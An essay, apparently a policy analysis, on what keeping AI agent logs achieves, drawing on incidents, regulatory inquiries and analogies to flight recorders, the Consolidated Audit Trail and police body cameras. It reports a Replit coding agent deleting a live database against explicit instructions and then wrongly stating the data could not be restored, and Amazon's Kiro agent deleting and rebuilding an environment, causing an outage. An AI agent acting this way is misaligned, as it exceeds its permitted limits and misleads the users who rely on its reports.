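Sometimes the outsider who reports a problem has no logs. In April 2026, somebody tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a digital key to its models and were using them outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included the Mythos Preview model without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the model within 90 minutes of learning about the access,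 so nearly all of the delay was in finding the problem.

### Agents that people were using for work

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which had records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation, in which the agent said it had run the command without permission. It also said he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and was able to.

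The record made clear within hours what had happened, partly because the person harmed was reading it at the time. The agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about whether it could be undone, so an investigator who relied only on the agent's account would have overestimated the damage. No retention rule or regulator was involved, but Replit's chief executive apologised publicly and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

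The retirement client is in a much worse position than Lemkin because she sees only the final message. She would have to complain, and perhaps file for arbitration, before she could read any of the steps behind it.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers in Amazon's cloud business had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service that customers use to track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence.

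Both accounts could be true. The logs presumably show which command the agent ran and which permissions it had, but not whether to blame the agent for choosing a drastic solution, the engineer for letting it, or the managers who set the permissions. Amazon was judging its own conduct, and outsiders had no logs they could use to challenge its conclusion. At a brokerage, the representative, the vendor and the model provider could similarly dispute who was to blame for the sale of 800 shares.

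The clearest example of legal liability is an older case involving a chatbot rather than an agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812 because its website's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, which was enough evidence because the tribunal needed to know only what the chatbot had told him, not why it had said it.

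### What the FTC and the European Commission want

Regulators have started to demand information that AI companies would not otherwise have to share. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

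A request for documents on safety incidents could easily include the transcripts of the runs in question, but that description doesn't settle whether it does. The transcripts matter because they would let the FTC's staff reach their own conclusion about the Philadelphia tip, whereas an internal report would show what Anthropic concluded. Testimony can add who was supposed to be monitoring the run, which neither the report nor the transcript contains.

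The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. As reported, these questions concern procedures more than individual runs. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August, the EU AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover internal tests because of its exemption for research.

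Neither inquiry has yet led to a penalty. Both depend on logs that the companies weren't clearly obliged to keep, because the Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems and the FTC has no general record rule for AI developers. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it couldn't have found the January incident in August, and the regulators would have had one fewer incident to ask about. This is an argument for retention, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to delete its transcripts unless the law forbids it.

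### Flight recorders

People who want agent logs kept often compare them to an aircraft's black boxes. The comparison is fair, but the recorders are only one part of the system for investigating accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every airline accident. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the agency that regulates them, and it can't fine anyone.

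The law also restricts what others can do with the recordings. The NTSB may not publish cockpit audio, though it can release relevant parts of the transcript. Courts can order the release of more only under strict conditions, and nobody can use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use cockpit recordings to punish pilots. Pilots accept a microphone in the cockpit partly because of these limits, which make it harder to blame individuals but help investigators learn what causes accidents.

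A recorder that holds too little can still lose the evidence. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours. The NTSB still found the cause, which was four missing bolts. Boeing had no record of the work during which they were removed. One of the most useful pieces of evidence was a photograph that Boeing staff had texted each other.

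Flying has become far safer since flight recorders were introduced, but engines, pilot training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody can say how much of the gain is due to the recorders. Their value in particular investigations is much easier to see. Independent investigators examine the recordings, and aviation law restricts their use in lawsuits. An agent log at a brokerage would have neither safeguard, and the client's lawyer would want to use it in a lawsuit.

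### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish an explanation because they had to combine data from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC then required the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that regulators read directly. It records every order for US shares and options from origin to execution or cancellation.

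Regulators can use the database to look for misconduct without waiting for a complaint or asking a firm for its files. In December 2022, the SEC charged a trader at a large asset manager and an accomplice with making at least $47 million by trading ahead of the manager's orders. It said its staff used the database to uncover the pattern. No single firm's records would have shown the pattern, since the two men traded through different firms and each trade looked ordinary on its own.

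The database costs close to $250 million a year to run, several times the early estimates, and the industry has fought over who should pay. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement. Critics also object that the government can follow the trades of millions of people it doesn't suspect of anything. The SEC responded in February 2025 by letting firms stop reporting customers' names, addresses and years of birth. In 2026 it issued a concept release, a request for public comment on the database before the agency drafts any rule.

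The database would already contain the orders from the retirement run, but not the client's request or the agent's reasons. A similar database of full agent logs would be far more intrusive. It would include the husband's diagnosis, and one successful theft would expose every firm's clients. A regulator could get some of the benefit by asking for much less, such as a marker on each order showing that an agent chose it. Staff could then look for unusual patterns in agents' trades and request full logs only for those trades.

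### Body cameras in Washington

Some also hope that people behave better when they know there is a record. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) tested this in Washington, DC, in one of the largest trials of its kind. The trial randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear a camera or go without, and compared the two groups on outcomes such as the use of force and complaints from the public. The differences were small, and none was statistically significant.

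Random assignment makes this much better evidence than regulators' before-and-after claims for the fines over unrecorded messages. But officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so the cameras may have affected both groups. The department had also been through years of reform, so it had less room to improve than a badly run force. And a camera may still help settle a complaint even if it doesn't change an officer's conduct.

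An agent's conduct depends on how its developer trained it and how the firm set it up, so any deterrent effect would have to be mainly on those companies. They have more time to consider the risk than an officer making an arrest, but they will consider it only if they expect somebody to look at the logs. The trial is a good reason not to assume that keeping logs is enough to improve behaviour.

### What a retention rule supplies

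In these cases, records led to results when at least some of four other conditions were met: someone routinely searched the records, a person independent of the operator could read them, the operator had to report what it found by a deadline, and a named person was responsible. The table compares a rule that only requires firms to keep agent logs with the duties US broker-dealers already have.

| Condition | Would a bare retention rule supply it? | What broker-dealers already have |
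|---|---|---|
| Routine search | No | A duty to supervise and to review correspondence, which may not extend to tool calls or reasoning |
| Independent reader | Partly, because the rule lets a regulator demand the log | SEC and FINRA examiners, and arbitrators after a complaint |
| Deadline for reporting | No | A FINRA rule that gives firms 30 days to report certain violations |
| Named responsible person | Only if the log has to include a name | Order records that identify the representative, and designated supervisors |

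An agent log would therefore be more useful at a brokerage than at a company with no regulator to examine it. If the SEC made tool calls regulated records, its existing examiners would read them and the brokerage's existing supervisors would have to answer for them. An AI developer with no such regulator could be held to the same retention rule and keep a large number of logs, but it could still decide for itself whether to examine them.

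The starting point of a reporting deadline also matters. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The Philadelphia tip was almost certainly too minor to qualify, but if it had qualified and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, a report on October 7 would have been on time, even though it came 81 days after the event. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to search for incidents, and arguably a reason to avoid searching. FINRA's 30-day deadline starts when the firm knows of the violation or should have known, so a firm can miss it even if it never looked for the violation.

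Naming a responsible person takes little effort but is easy to do badly. The record of the retirement run names the representative because she clicked "approve". She never saw the reasoning, can't change the system prompt and didn't choose the model. If hers is the only name in the record, a regulator can easily blame her, even if the fault lay in guidance that a manager approved without testing it. Also naming whoever is responsible for the agent's configuration would make that less likely.

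Retention alone may be enough for the retirement client, because she has complained and an arbitrator can read the log and order the firm to pay. It doesn't help clients who were affected by the same fault but never noticed it. The firm would keep the evidence for three years and could then lawfully delete it without anyone having told those clients.
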